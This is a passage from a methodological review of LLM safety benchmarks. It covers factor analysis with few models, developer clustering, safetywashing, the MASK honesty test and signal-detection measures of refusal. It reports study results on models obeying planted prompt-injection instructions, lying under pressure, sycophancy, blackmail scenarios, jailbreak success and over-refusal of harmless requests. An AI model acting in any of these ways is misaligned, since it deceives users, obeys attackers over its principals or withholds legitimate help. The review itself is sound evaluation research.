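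| Test of two or more factors | Parallel analysis | Parallel analysis, CFI, RMSEA, held-out likelihood, BIC |

**Number and mix of models.** A typical chance correlation is about 0.21 with 24 models and 0.09 with 134. Noise of that size cannot produce a mean correlation of 0.54, but it can hide the small differences between correlations that would reveal a second factor. Petrova and Burden's five best models all come from Anthropic or OpenAI, and their three worst from Mistral. If a few developers train more thoroughly against every kind of bad behaviour, those behaviours will be correlated across the sample even if they are unrelated within any single model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a broader set, with open models from one billion parameters upwards, but it contains many versions of the same models.

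When one judge scores every benchmark, any leniency towards a model's style raises all of that model's scores and strengthens a general factor. Petrova and Burden compared three judges from different developers on about 450 conversations and found that they ranked replies similarly, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.77 between their main judge and the other two. Using different judges for different benchmarks can instead split one trait into several factors. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the two benchmarks behind the contextual harm factor, are also the only two that rely on string matching, which adds to the doubt about that factor.

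An average over 24 scenarios contains more random error than an ability estimated from several hundred items. Random error pulls correlations towards zero, so it can't have produced Petrova and Burden's general factor and may have weakened it. Averaging does hide any structure within a behaviour, such as a difference, within sycophancy, between resisting flattery and resisting a false claim of expertise. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could look for such structure because they had 134 sets of replies to the same items. With 24 models and 877 scenarios, chance alone would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 50, so an item-level analysis could detect only very broad factors.

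## What can a few dozen related models show?

Both factor studies drew conclusions about dozens of behaviours or thousands of prompts from a small number of language models. Factor analyses of human tests usually include several hundred people, whereas datasets about language models have many test items and few models. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's online textbook describes a dataset of 48 models and 12,257 questions from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their sample of 134 models as large for a study of language models but small by the standards of human testing.

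A correlation matrix computed from n models has at most n − 1 eigenvalues above zero. Stewart and colleagues analyse HarmBench data from 81 models on 398 prompts, which give 79,003 pairwise correlations, but at least 318 of the 398 eigenvalues are exactly zero. A matrix with any zero eigenvalue has a determinant of zero and no inverse. Two standard checks before a factor analysis are Bartlett's test, which uses the determinant, and the Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin measure, which uses the inverse. Petrova and Burden could not run either check because they had only 24 models for 37 behaviours.

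Adding prompts does not make up for having few models. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, point out that more items make the estimate of a model's ability more precise, but only more models do the same for an item's parameters. For example, consider a prompt of average difficulty with a true discrimination of 1, and 81 models whose abilities follow a normal distribution. Even if every model's ability were known exactly, the 95% interval for the discrimination would run from about 0.4 to 1.6, which corresponds to loadings from 0.25 to 0.68.

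### The error in a single correlation

The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

Suppose two behaviours correlate at 0.54, the average in Petrova and Burden's table, across 24 models. Fisher's z is then 0.604, with a standard error of 1/√21, or 0.218. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.176 to 1.032 for z, which converts to 0.17 to 0.77 for the correlation. The two behaviours could therefore share anywhere from 3% to 60% of their variance.

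| Independent models | 95% interval around r = 0.54 |
|---|---|
| 9 | −0.19 to 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.17 to 0.77 |
| 81 | 0.36 to 0.68 |
| 134 | 0.41 to 0.65 |

Averaging over all 666 pairs of behaviours reduces the error less than one might expect, because every pair is measured on the same 24 models. The formula also assumes that the models are independent draws from some population, but Petrova and Burden's 24 models come from nine developers. If each developer's models were copies of one another, the row for nine models would apply, and the interval would include zero. The correct interval lies somewhere between those in the two rows.

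### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* shows how much such estimates can change in practice. It examines whether a developer choosing a model for an AI agent (a system that uses tools and takes actions) could replace one safety benchmark with another. The study ran four benchmarks, with their official code and scoring, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

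| Benchmark | What the model does | Models with a usable score |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Labels 571 recorded agent sessions as safe or unsafe | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Handles 300 cases in which a tool returns planted instructions | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Receives 44 harmful tasks that take several steps | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Works through 100 cases with planted instructions in a simulated Slack workspace | 5 |

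The team saw an apparent trade-off in early results from seven models, but it disappeared with 18. Among the seven, models that completed less of AgentHarm's harmful work were worse at recognising harmless R-Judge sessions as harmless, a measure called specificity. The trade-off was plausible, since over-cautious models might refuse harmful tasks and also see danger where there is none. The rank correlation was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18.

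Seven models were too few to support the claim. Two unrelated rankings of seven independent models have a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative, about one time in seven. When the team drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is also about what chance would produce. Another R-Judge result also weakened as models were added. Specificity correlated at 0.85 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on the first nine models, but at only 0.16 on 20 models.

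The larger sample did not settle the question either. Dropping one of the eight developers at a time moved the estimate from +0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39. Random error in the prompts is unlikely to explain this spread, because split-half reliability was at least 0.96 for each of the three main benchmarks. The uncertainty comes from which models were in the sample.

The other two pairs of benchmarks also disagreed. R-Judge and InjecAgent scores correlated at +0.30, and InjecAgent and AgentHarm scores correlated at −0.33. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge specificity. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well without refusing anything.

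The audit's principal component analysis used these three safety scores and two knowledge tests. With rank correlations, which limit the influence of extreme scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 48.7% to 40.8%. That share corresponds to an eigenvalue of 2.04 out of 5, below the threshold of 2.18 from random data, so parallel analysis kept no factor. AgentHarm loaded in the opposite direction from the other four scores, but its direction reversed when the team left out Meta's models.

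One of the audit's firmest results needs no correlations. R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe sessions that the model catches). Of the 571 sessions, 301 are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 301/571, or 0.527, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

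Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe sessions to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest specificity of any model (0.97) but scored only 0.702. The constant answer would score 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe sessions. A factor analysis of the F1 scores would partly measure how often models answer "unsafe".

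### Checks against outside behaviour

The team also compared the safety scores with three behaviours that none of the four benchmarks covers directly: success at ordinary customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks. To control for knowledge, they converted all scores to ranks, subtracted the part predicted by a combined score on MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and correlated what was left.

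| Safety score, adjusted for knowledge | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (specificity) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Knowledge alone correlated with task success at +0.60, and no safety score added anything detectable. This could be evidence of discriminant validity, since a safety score should not just measure competence, but the researchers say their null result does not establish it. With 18 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger, and the interval for AgentHarm and task success runs from −0.79 to +0.23.

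The only strong correlation is +0.72, between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, based on 19 models. The jailbreak test wraps harmful requests from the StrongREJECT set in three published attack templates. Both tests score whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is convergent evidence about harmful compliance but little evidence about safety in general. AgentHarm's correlation with over-refusal on XSTest was close to zero (−0.01, on 17 models), which is some evidence that blanket refusal did not produce the +0.72 correlation.

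To allow for related models, the team computed the interval for this estimate by repeatedly drawing developers at random with replacement, taking all the models of each developer drawn, and recalculating the correlation. The interval was +0.17 to +0.97. Fisher's formula, which treats all 19 models as independent, would have given about +0.38 to +0.89. The lower end is even less certain because two models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval by developer would have been −0.22 to +0.90.

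### Models from the same developer

Developers reuse training data, fine-tuning methods and rules about what to refuse from one model to the next, so a second model from the same company adds less information than a model from a different company. Of the 81 models in HELM Safety, 21 come from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. Stewart and colleagues call their set a convenience sample and warn that models from one developer are not independent examinees.

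The audit put rough numbers on this when its researchers expanded their sample to 41 models from 12 organisations for two of the outside tests. Within six developers they correlated knowledge with safety:

| Developer | Models | Knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Knowledge and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
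| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

Each row covers four to eight models, so no single row is strong evidence on its own. The averages, weighted by the number of models, are −0.14 and +0.26. Differences between developers were larger and more consistent. Across the seven developers with at least three models, these differences accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in the blackmail and leaking ranks and 57% in the jailbreak ranks, after adjustment for knowledge.

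These shares allow an estimate of how much information the sample really contains. If a share s₁ of the variance in one score and s₂ in another lies between developers, and each developer contributes m models, the chance error in the correlation between two unrelated scores is about what one would get from

n / (1 + (m − 1) s₁s₂)

independent models. Putting in 33 models, about five per developer, and shares of 0.34 and 0.57 gives 19. The penalty grows as developers add more models to the sample, so a leaderboard can double in size without coming close to doubling the evidence.

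Results can also change as newer models are added. Among the original 21 models, knowledge correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, which would mean that more knowledgeable models behaved worse. The correlation was +0.07 among the 19 models added later and −0.16 among all 40 with usable scores. Newer models may behave differently, or the first figure may have been a fluke. The interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which is consistent with either explanation. The results are also hard to reproduce exactly, because the team used the models through online services and could not fix the version each service supplied.

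### Twelve models on four benchmarks

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller check with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks rules to reach a target. Some models ranked very differently across the benchmarks. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest misconduct rate on ODCV-Bench but followed the planted instructions in every AgentDojo case.

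To summarise the agreement, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 when every benchmark puts the models in the same order. They found W = 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, and concluded that the rankings were no more alike than random ones. W does not have a chance value of zero. With four random rankings it averages 1/4, so 0.10 means that the benchmarks disagreed slightly more than chance would predict. It corresponds to an average rank correlation of

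(4 × 0.10 − 1) / (4 − 1) = −0.20

The calculation covers the 11 models with a score on all four benchmarks. Ten of them scored exactly 0.00 on InjecAgent, so that benchmark contributed almost nothing to the ranking except ties, which lower W. Recomputing W from the published scores with the standard correction for ties gives about 0.19, still below the chance level.

The check would also have missed a modest common factor. With 11 models, the average correlation in the sample has to reach about 0.28 before W passes the usual 5% threshold. Li and colleagues read the result as consistent with independent dimensions of safety, but it is also consistent with many other structures. Their strongest single association, −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, had a p-value of 0.016, which was not significant after correction for six comparisons. The table does show that the choice of benchmark changes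 which of these models looks safest. Within AgentDojo, the four simulated workspaces that most models completed gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, so the disagreement between benchmarks is unlikely to be just noise.

### Proposed remedies

Resampling by developer, as in the audit, takes little compute and gives more realistic intervals, but its reliability depends on the number of developers. Eight developers allow only 6,435 distinct resamples, and the audit presents its interval as a description of this sample, not a formal test. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between families of language models separately from the variation within them. It covers more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, far more than any safety suite does.

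In item response theory, the common remedy is to regularise the estimates by adding a prior, like the one that steadied the discrimination estimates of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses bell-shaped priors because they stabilise the estimates when items far outnumber models. However, a prior cannot supply the missing information, so with few models the estimates depend more on the analyst's assumptions.

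Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four estimation tools on response tables simulated from the characteristics of six widely used benchmarks, under 18,000 conditions. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Abilities are unlikely to be normally distributed in a sample with a cluster of frontier models and a tail of small open ones. Stewart and colleagues used variational inference, one of the four tools compared.

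Held-out prediction avoids some of these problems, since a structure that fits noise should predict new data badly. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge a benchmarking framework by how efficiently it predicts performance on unseen tasks, and they collected the responses of 65 models to 109,564 items for this purpose. The difficulty of the test depends on which data the analyst hides. Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the individual responses, so they could still use each model's other answers, and those of related models, for the prediction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues hid whole models, which makes prediction harder. Hiding all of one developer's models at a time would make it harder still, and would come closest to testing whether a structure holds for an unseen developer.

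*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, a 2025 study of 17 models, reports only composite scores because its researchers argue that language models do not meet the assumptions of factor analysis. Stewart and colleagues go ahead with their analysis but limit their claims. They cite a 2026 article by their co-author Preston Botter, *Large language model benchmarks as measurement systems*, which sets out eight open problems. In their view, when many of the models share a lineage, good predictions alone do not show that an analysis has recovered the right item parameters, and no one has established that separate item estimates are adequate for groups as small as 21 and 11 models. They therefore used simpler tests to compare developers, and they concede that the same problems affect those tests.

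## Can safety scores be separated from general capability?

A model may score higher on a safety test because its developer trained it to behave better, or because it understands test questions better in general. In *Safetywashing*, a term they use for presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely more than 20 safety scores follow general capability. Later studies have adapted parts of their method.

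### Capability scores and training compute

Ren and colleagues worked in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and the common-sense test HellaSwag, and standardised them.
2. They computed the first principal component of these scores. A model's value on this component is its capability score.
3. They ran the same models on the safety benchmarks, reversed any measure on which a low number is good, and correlated each measure with the capability score.

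They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and ignores the distances between scores. For n models without ties it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that the capability score ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and a safety test ranks them B, A, C, D, E. Two of the differences are 1 and the others are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

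The team separately analysed 26 chat models and 27 base models (trained only to predict text). Among the chat models, the first component explained 70.8% of the variance in the 12 capability benchmarks. This is consistent with the benchmarks' mean correlation of 0.675, which implies a minimum of 70.2%. The models ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Mixtral 8x22B, which is a few hundred times larger. Qwen's capability score is about 2.6 standard deviations below the chat-model average, and Mixtral's is about 1.7 above it.

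Strong correlations are easier to find across such a wide range of capability. If a safety score rises in a straight line with capability and correlates with it at 0.81, halving the spread of capability while keeping the same scatter around the line lowers the correlation to about 0.57. Frontier models span a narrower range, so they would probably show weaker correlations than Ren and colleagues found, even on the same benchmarks.

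The second check replaces the capability score with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. Where no public estimate existed, the team approximated it as

6 × training tokens × parameters

A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations to train. Compute figures were available for 21 of the 26 chat models. Compute is a useful check because it is not a test score, so a shared question format cannot produce the correlation. But the check is not independent, because the models rank in nearly the same order by compute as by capability (a correlation of 0.965 for the base models).

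### Results by area

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. They call anything below 0.40 low. These are their results for the chat models:

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
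| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Oversight of stronger models | GPQA | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Ethical knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Ethical behaviour | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| | Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.34 |
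| Static robustness | ANLI | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Dynamic robustness | Three jailbreak attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 | −0.09 to −0.23 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 (with accuracy) | |
| | RMS calibration error | 0.20 (with accuracy) | |
| Weaponization | WMDP, three subjects | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.83 to −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the benchmarks largely track capability. In the table, 10 of the 22 measures have a correlation with capability above 0.40, counting the three attacks and the three WMDP subjects separately. Another six have a correlation below −0.40. These six cannot be used for safetywashing, because a developer cannot raise the score by building a more capable model. The sign makes no difference to a factor analysis, though, and capability accounts for a substantial part of the differences between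 models on 16 of the 22 measures.

The "alignment" benchmarks measure how much people, or a language model standing in for them, like a reply. In Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. People prefer competent answers, so the high correlation with general capability is unsurprising. Ren and colleagues argue that developers can use such scores to claim progress on alignment when they have only built a more capable model.

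The robustness results split by the type of attack. ANLI and AdvGLUE are fixed sets of questions, chosen or altered to fool the language models of the time, and stronger models answer them correctly. Scores on the ordinary questions from which AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ derive already correlate with capability at 0.62, so the alterations did little to make them a separate test. Jailbreaks, by contrast, succeed somewhat more often on more capable models. The team found the same split in image classifiers, where accuracy on a fixed set of difficult photographs correlates with ordinary accuracy at 0.98, while resistance to a computed attack correlates with it at −0.42.

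Calibration is the clearest case of two measures with one name. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The RMS calibration error measures the gap directly. The Brier score, on which lower is better, adds a second term:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score is useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, but across models it mostly ranks them by accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated and lower is better. A model that is 95% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it scores 0.0925, much better than the perfectly calibrated 60% model.

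Bias benchmarks had low correlations with capability, except for the disambiguated questions in BBQ. These questions include enough information to determine the answer, and accuracy on them correlates with capability at 0.77. BBQ's ambiguous questions leave that information out, and a biased model falls back on a stereotype. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the disambiguated result as a safety metric.

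WMDP tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and a model scores well by lacking that knowledge, so the negative correlation with general capability is almost true by definition. The sycophancy result is more informative. More capable chat models were more likely to repeat the user's opinion back to them, possibly because they were trained to give pleasing answers.

With 26 models, these correlations are imprecise. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.91 for TruthfulQA, and of 0.01 to 0.68 for a benchmark at the 0.40 threshold. Any related models in the sample would widen both intervals. TruthfulQA is clearly correlated with capability in this set of models, but the classification of benchmarks such as AdvGLUE++ (0.46) and ambiguous BBQ (−0.37) could change with another sample.

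### What later studies repeated

Before *Safetywashing*, Sun and colleagues reported in *TrustLLM* that trustworthiness and usefulness were linked. Models that were good at ordinary language inference also resisted adversarial changes to the input better, and the trustworthiness rankings often resembled those of utility leaderboards such as MT-Bench. The study did not compute a capability score or adjust for one.

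Petrova and Burden later tested whether the general factor behind their 37 behaviours is capability under another name. They correlated each model's factor score with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. For the 19 models with an index value, the correlation was 0.72. Squaring it gives the share of variance that a straight-line relation explains:

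0.72² = 0.52

so capability accounts for about 52% of the differences in the general factor and leaves 48% unexplained. With 19 models the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.88, and the share could lie anywhere from 16% to 78%.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analyzes single prompts rather than whole benchmarks. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional IRT model to the answers of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six that measure general reasoning and ten from a safety suite. The fitting procedure did not use these categories. Repeated runs produced the same two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety after the benchmarks that correlated with each.

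Four of the benchmarks or their prompts also appear in *Safetywashing*, which allows a rough comparison:

| Benchmark | Ren and colleagues: capability | Ai2: reasoning | Ai2: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| BBQ | −0.37 (ambiguous), 0.77 (disambiguated) | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.89 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | −0.28 to −0.43 (under attack) | 0.32 | −0.90 |
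| XSTest | | 0.46 | −0.53 |

The direction of a dimension in such a model is arbitrary, so only the size of HarmBench's −0.90 matters here. GPQA and WMDP behave almost identically in the two studies, even though the models, methods and type of correlation differ. BBQ follows reasoning closely, as in Burnell and colleagues' 2023 study, where it loaded on the reasoning factor. HarmBench has a modest positive relation to reasoning in Ai2's results, but a negative one when Ren and colleagues wrapped its requests in jailbreaks. The difference may be due to the jailbreaks, the newer models or both.

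Some benchmarks mix prompts that align with safety and prompts that align with reasoning. WildJailbreak has 2,250 prompts, and 250 of them are harmless requests that check for needless refusals. Those 250 align more with reasoning and the rest with safety. In HarmBench, requests to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, align much less with the safety dimension than requests for phishing emails. A model can also fail a single prompt because of either bias or weak reasoning. Ai2 gives the example of a BBQ question about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, where a wrong answer may come from a stereotype about age or from losing track of who did what.

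BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a baseline that assumes a model does as well on each question as it does on the benchmark overall. Ai2 acknowledges that all the models in the study date from March 2025 or earlier and that other benchmarks might produce other dimensions. The safety dimension is also narrow. The six benchmarks most strongly related to it all use harmful requests or jailbreaks, while BBQ, WMDP and ToxiGen, which measures toxicity, are only weakly related to it.

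None of these studies recomputed all the correlations from *Safetywashing* on newer models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have the largest set of recent models, but they did not measure capability.

### Honesty without accuracy

A test can also be designed to exclude capability. TruthfulQA rewards a model for knowing the right answer, so an ignorant model looks dishonest and a well-informed liar could look honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when nothing is at stake. The team overlaps with the one behind *Safetywashing*.

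Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test yields three values:

- **S, the statement.** The model answers a prompt in which some other goal gives it a reason to state a falsehood.
- **B, the belief.** The model answers neutral questions about the same fact, three times over, with two further indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers conflict, the example counts as "no belief".
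- **T, the truth.** This comes from the dataset.

The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if its statement differs from its belief. Its honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which it lies. A model that wrongly believes a rate was 4% and states that figure is inaccurate but honest.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models from five families, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60. This appears to separate honesty cleanly from capability, since accuracy rises with scale while honesty falls on the same examples.

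Part of the −0.60 correlation with capability may come from the scoring. An example cannot count as a lie if the model has no consistent belief about it, and larger models pass the consistency check more often. For example, if a small model holds consistent beliefs on half of the examples and lies on 60% of those, it lies on 30% of all examples and gets an honesty score of 0.70. A large model that holds consistent beliefs on 90% of the examples and lies on half of those gets 0.55. The large model scores lower even though it lies less often when it has a consistent belief. Leaving out the examples without a consistent belief avoids this problem, and the team did so when it compared lying with how much models prefer honest outcomes to dishonest ones. It is more certain that the correlation with capability is low than that it is negative.

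### Partial correlation

If a test is not designed to separate safety from capability, analysts can try to remove the effect of capability from its scores afterwards. A partial correlation measures how closely two scores are related among models of equal capability.

Let x and y be two standardised safety scores and c a standardised capability score. The best straight-line prediction of x from c is r_xc × c. Subtracting it leaves a remainder with variance 1 − r_xc², and the same applies to y. The correlation between the two remainders is

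r_xy·c = (r_xy − r_xc r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

For example, suppose that a truthfulness test and a bias test correlate at 0.60 and that each correlates at 0.70 with capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 between them. What remains is

(0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.22

If each test correlated with capability at only 0.30, the partial correlation would be (0.60 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.56, and capability would explain little of the agreement.

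The formula also gives a rough answer about Petrova and Burden's general factor. Their behaviours correlate at 0.54 on average, which corresponds to a typical loading of 0.73. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, a typical behaviour correlates with capability at 0.72 × 0.73, or 0.53. Removing capability then lowers the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to

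(0.54 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.36

and the largest eigenvalue from 22.3 to about 14, still well above the 5.34 that parallel analysis required. At the top of the interval, with a correlation of 0.88 between the factor and capability, the eigenvalue would be about 8. Capability therefore weakens the general factor but probably does not account for it.

This conclusion is less certain because capability scores contain measurement error, so partial correlation removes too little of the effect of capability. In the truthfulness and bias example, suppose that 80% of the variance in the capability score is real and 20% is noise. The product of the two true correlations with capability is then 0.49 / 0.8 = 0.61. This is slightly more than the 0.60 correlation between truthfulness and bias, so the leftover correlation of 0.22 disappears.

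Two of the correlations among three variables limit the third, because a partial correlation must lie between −1 and 1. This gives a little information about the sample even without a capability measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.56 between ability on TruthfulQA and ability on the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests written in unusual styles. If TruthfulQA correlated with capability at 0.81 among their models too, refusal on the other benchmark would have to correlate with capability somewhere between −0.94 and 0.03. Refusal could then hardly rise with capability, which would agree with the jailbreak results in *Safetywashing*. The 0.81 assumption may be wrong, because the two teams scored TruthfulQA differently.

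### Three explanations for a high correlation

A safety benchmark that correlates with capability may simply be a test of knowledge or reasoning. This is the most likely reason that GPQA and disambiguated BBQ correlate with capability.

The second possibility is that more capable models really are safer in some respects, because some good behaviour takes skill. In Petrova and Burden's scenario about a founder with a loss-making subscription business, a model has to see that the figures don't work in order to resist the founder. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but they cite the WMDP results as evidence that overall risk does not necessarily fall.

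A third explanation is that rich developers spend more both on compute and on teaching models to refuse, to be honest and to resist manipulation. Petrova and Burden found that closed models averaged 4.05 out of 5 and open models 3.41, and they attribute the gap mainly to greater investment in alignment training and adversarial testing. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B came seventh of 24, above several closed models.

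Which explanation is right affects what researchers should do. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues advise them to move away from safety properties that improve with capability, because those will probably get better without special effort as models get larger. This is good advice if capability itself causes the improvement, but if the cause is the safety training that accompanies greater capability, the improvement would stop when the training did.

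Published scores for finished models can't settle the matter, because size, skill and safety training increase together. An experiment that changes one of them at a time could, since the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Larger model, same safety training | Same model, more safety training | Conduct outside the test as the model grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark tests capability | Score rises | Score hardly changes | No improvement |
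| Capable models are safer | Score rises | Score may rise | Improves |
| Rich developers do both | Score hardly changes | Score rises | No improvement |

Existing evidence covers parts of this table. Families of models from one developer come closest to the first experiment, although a developer may also train its larger models more carefully. In Petrova and Burden's ranking, Alibaba's Qwen3 models score 3.31, 3.32, 3.45 and 3.77 as they grow from 14 to 235 billion parameters, but Mistral's largest model scores lower than its small one (2.92 against 3.05). Differences between developers are much larger, accounting for 85% of the variance in the 24 overall scores, compared with about 35% expected by chance with nine developers. The third explanation predicts this, but developers also differ in how capable their models are.

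In the second experiment, the MASK team tested two ways of making the same models more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of Llama 2 7B and 13B by 12.2 and 8.8 points respectively. Adjusting the models' internal representations towards honesty raised them by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Neither method was meant to teach the models any facts, so the gains are direct evidence that MASK measures something other than knowledge. Running the same experiment on TruthfulQA, BBQ and the other benchmarks in the table of correlations would show which of them respond to safety training.

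The third column requires records of what models do in use, or at least results from tests unlike the benchmark in question. The audit of agent-safety benchmarks tried this, adjusting for knowledge, but with about 20 models it could detect only strong relationships.

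## Is the common factor only a tendency to refuse?

Capability explains roughly half of the general factor that Petrova and Burden found. Refusal strictness, a model's readiness to refuse requests that are harmful or only look harmful, could explain much of the rest. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AdvBench reward only refusals of harmful requests, so a program that declined every prompt would get a perfect score on all three. A high score can therefore come from recognising harm well or from refusing many requests of every kind.

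### Discrimination and strictness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates the two. A harmful request is the signal and a refusal is the response. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The theory assumes that each request appears more or less dangerous to the model, that these levels follow one bell curve for harmless requests and another of equal width for harmful ones, and that the model refuses whenever the level passes a threshold. Then

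d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion to standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the model refuses readily.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
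|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 | 0 |
| Model B | 98% | 40% | 2.05 + 0.25 = 2.31 | −0.90 |

Model B scores eight points higher than Model A on a benchmark of harmful requests, although it is worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If A's developer lowered its refusal threshold to match B's, A would refuse 98.5% of harmful requests and 35% of harmless ones, which is more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones than B refuses.

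### XSTest and OR-Bench

Measuring F takes harmless prompts that a careless model might refuse. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 of them, including questions about killing time at an airport and buying a can of coke. They added 200 unsafe prompts, most of them minimal edits of the safe ones. Annotators then read every reply and marked it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. The rates of full refusal give these values:

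| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38% | 2.9 | −1.1 |
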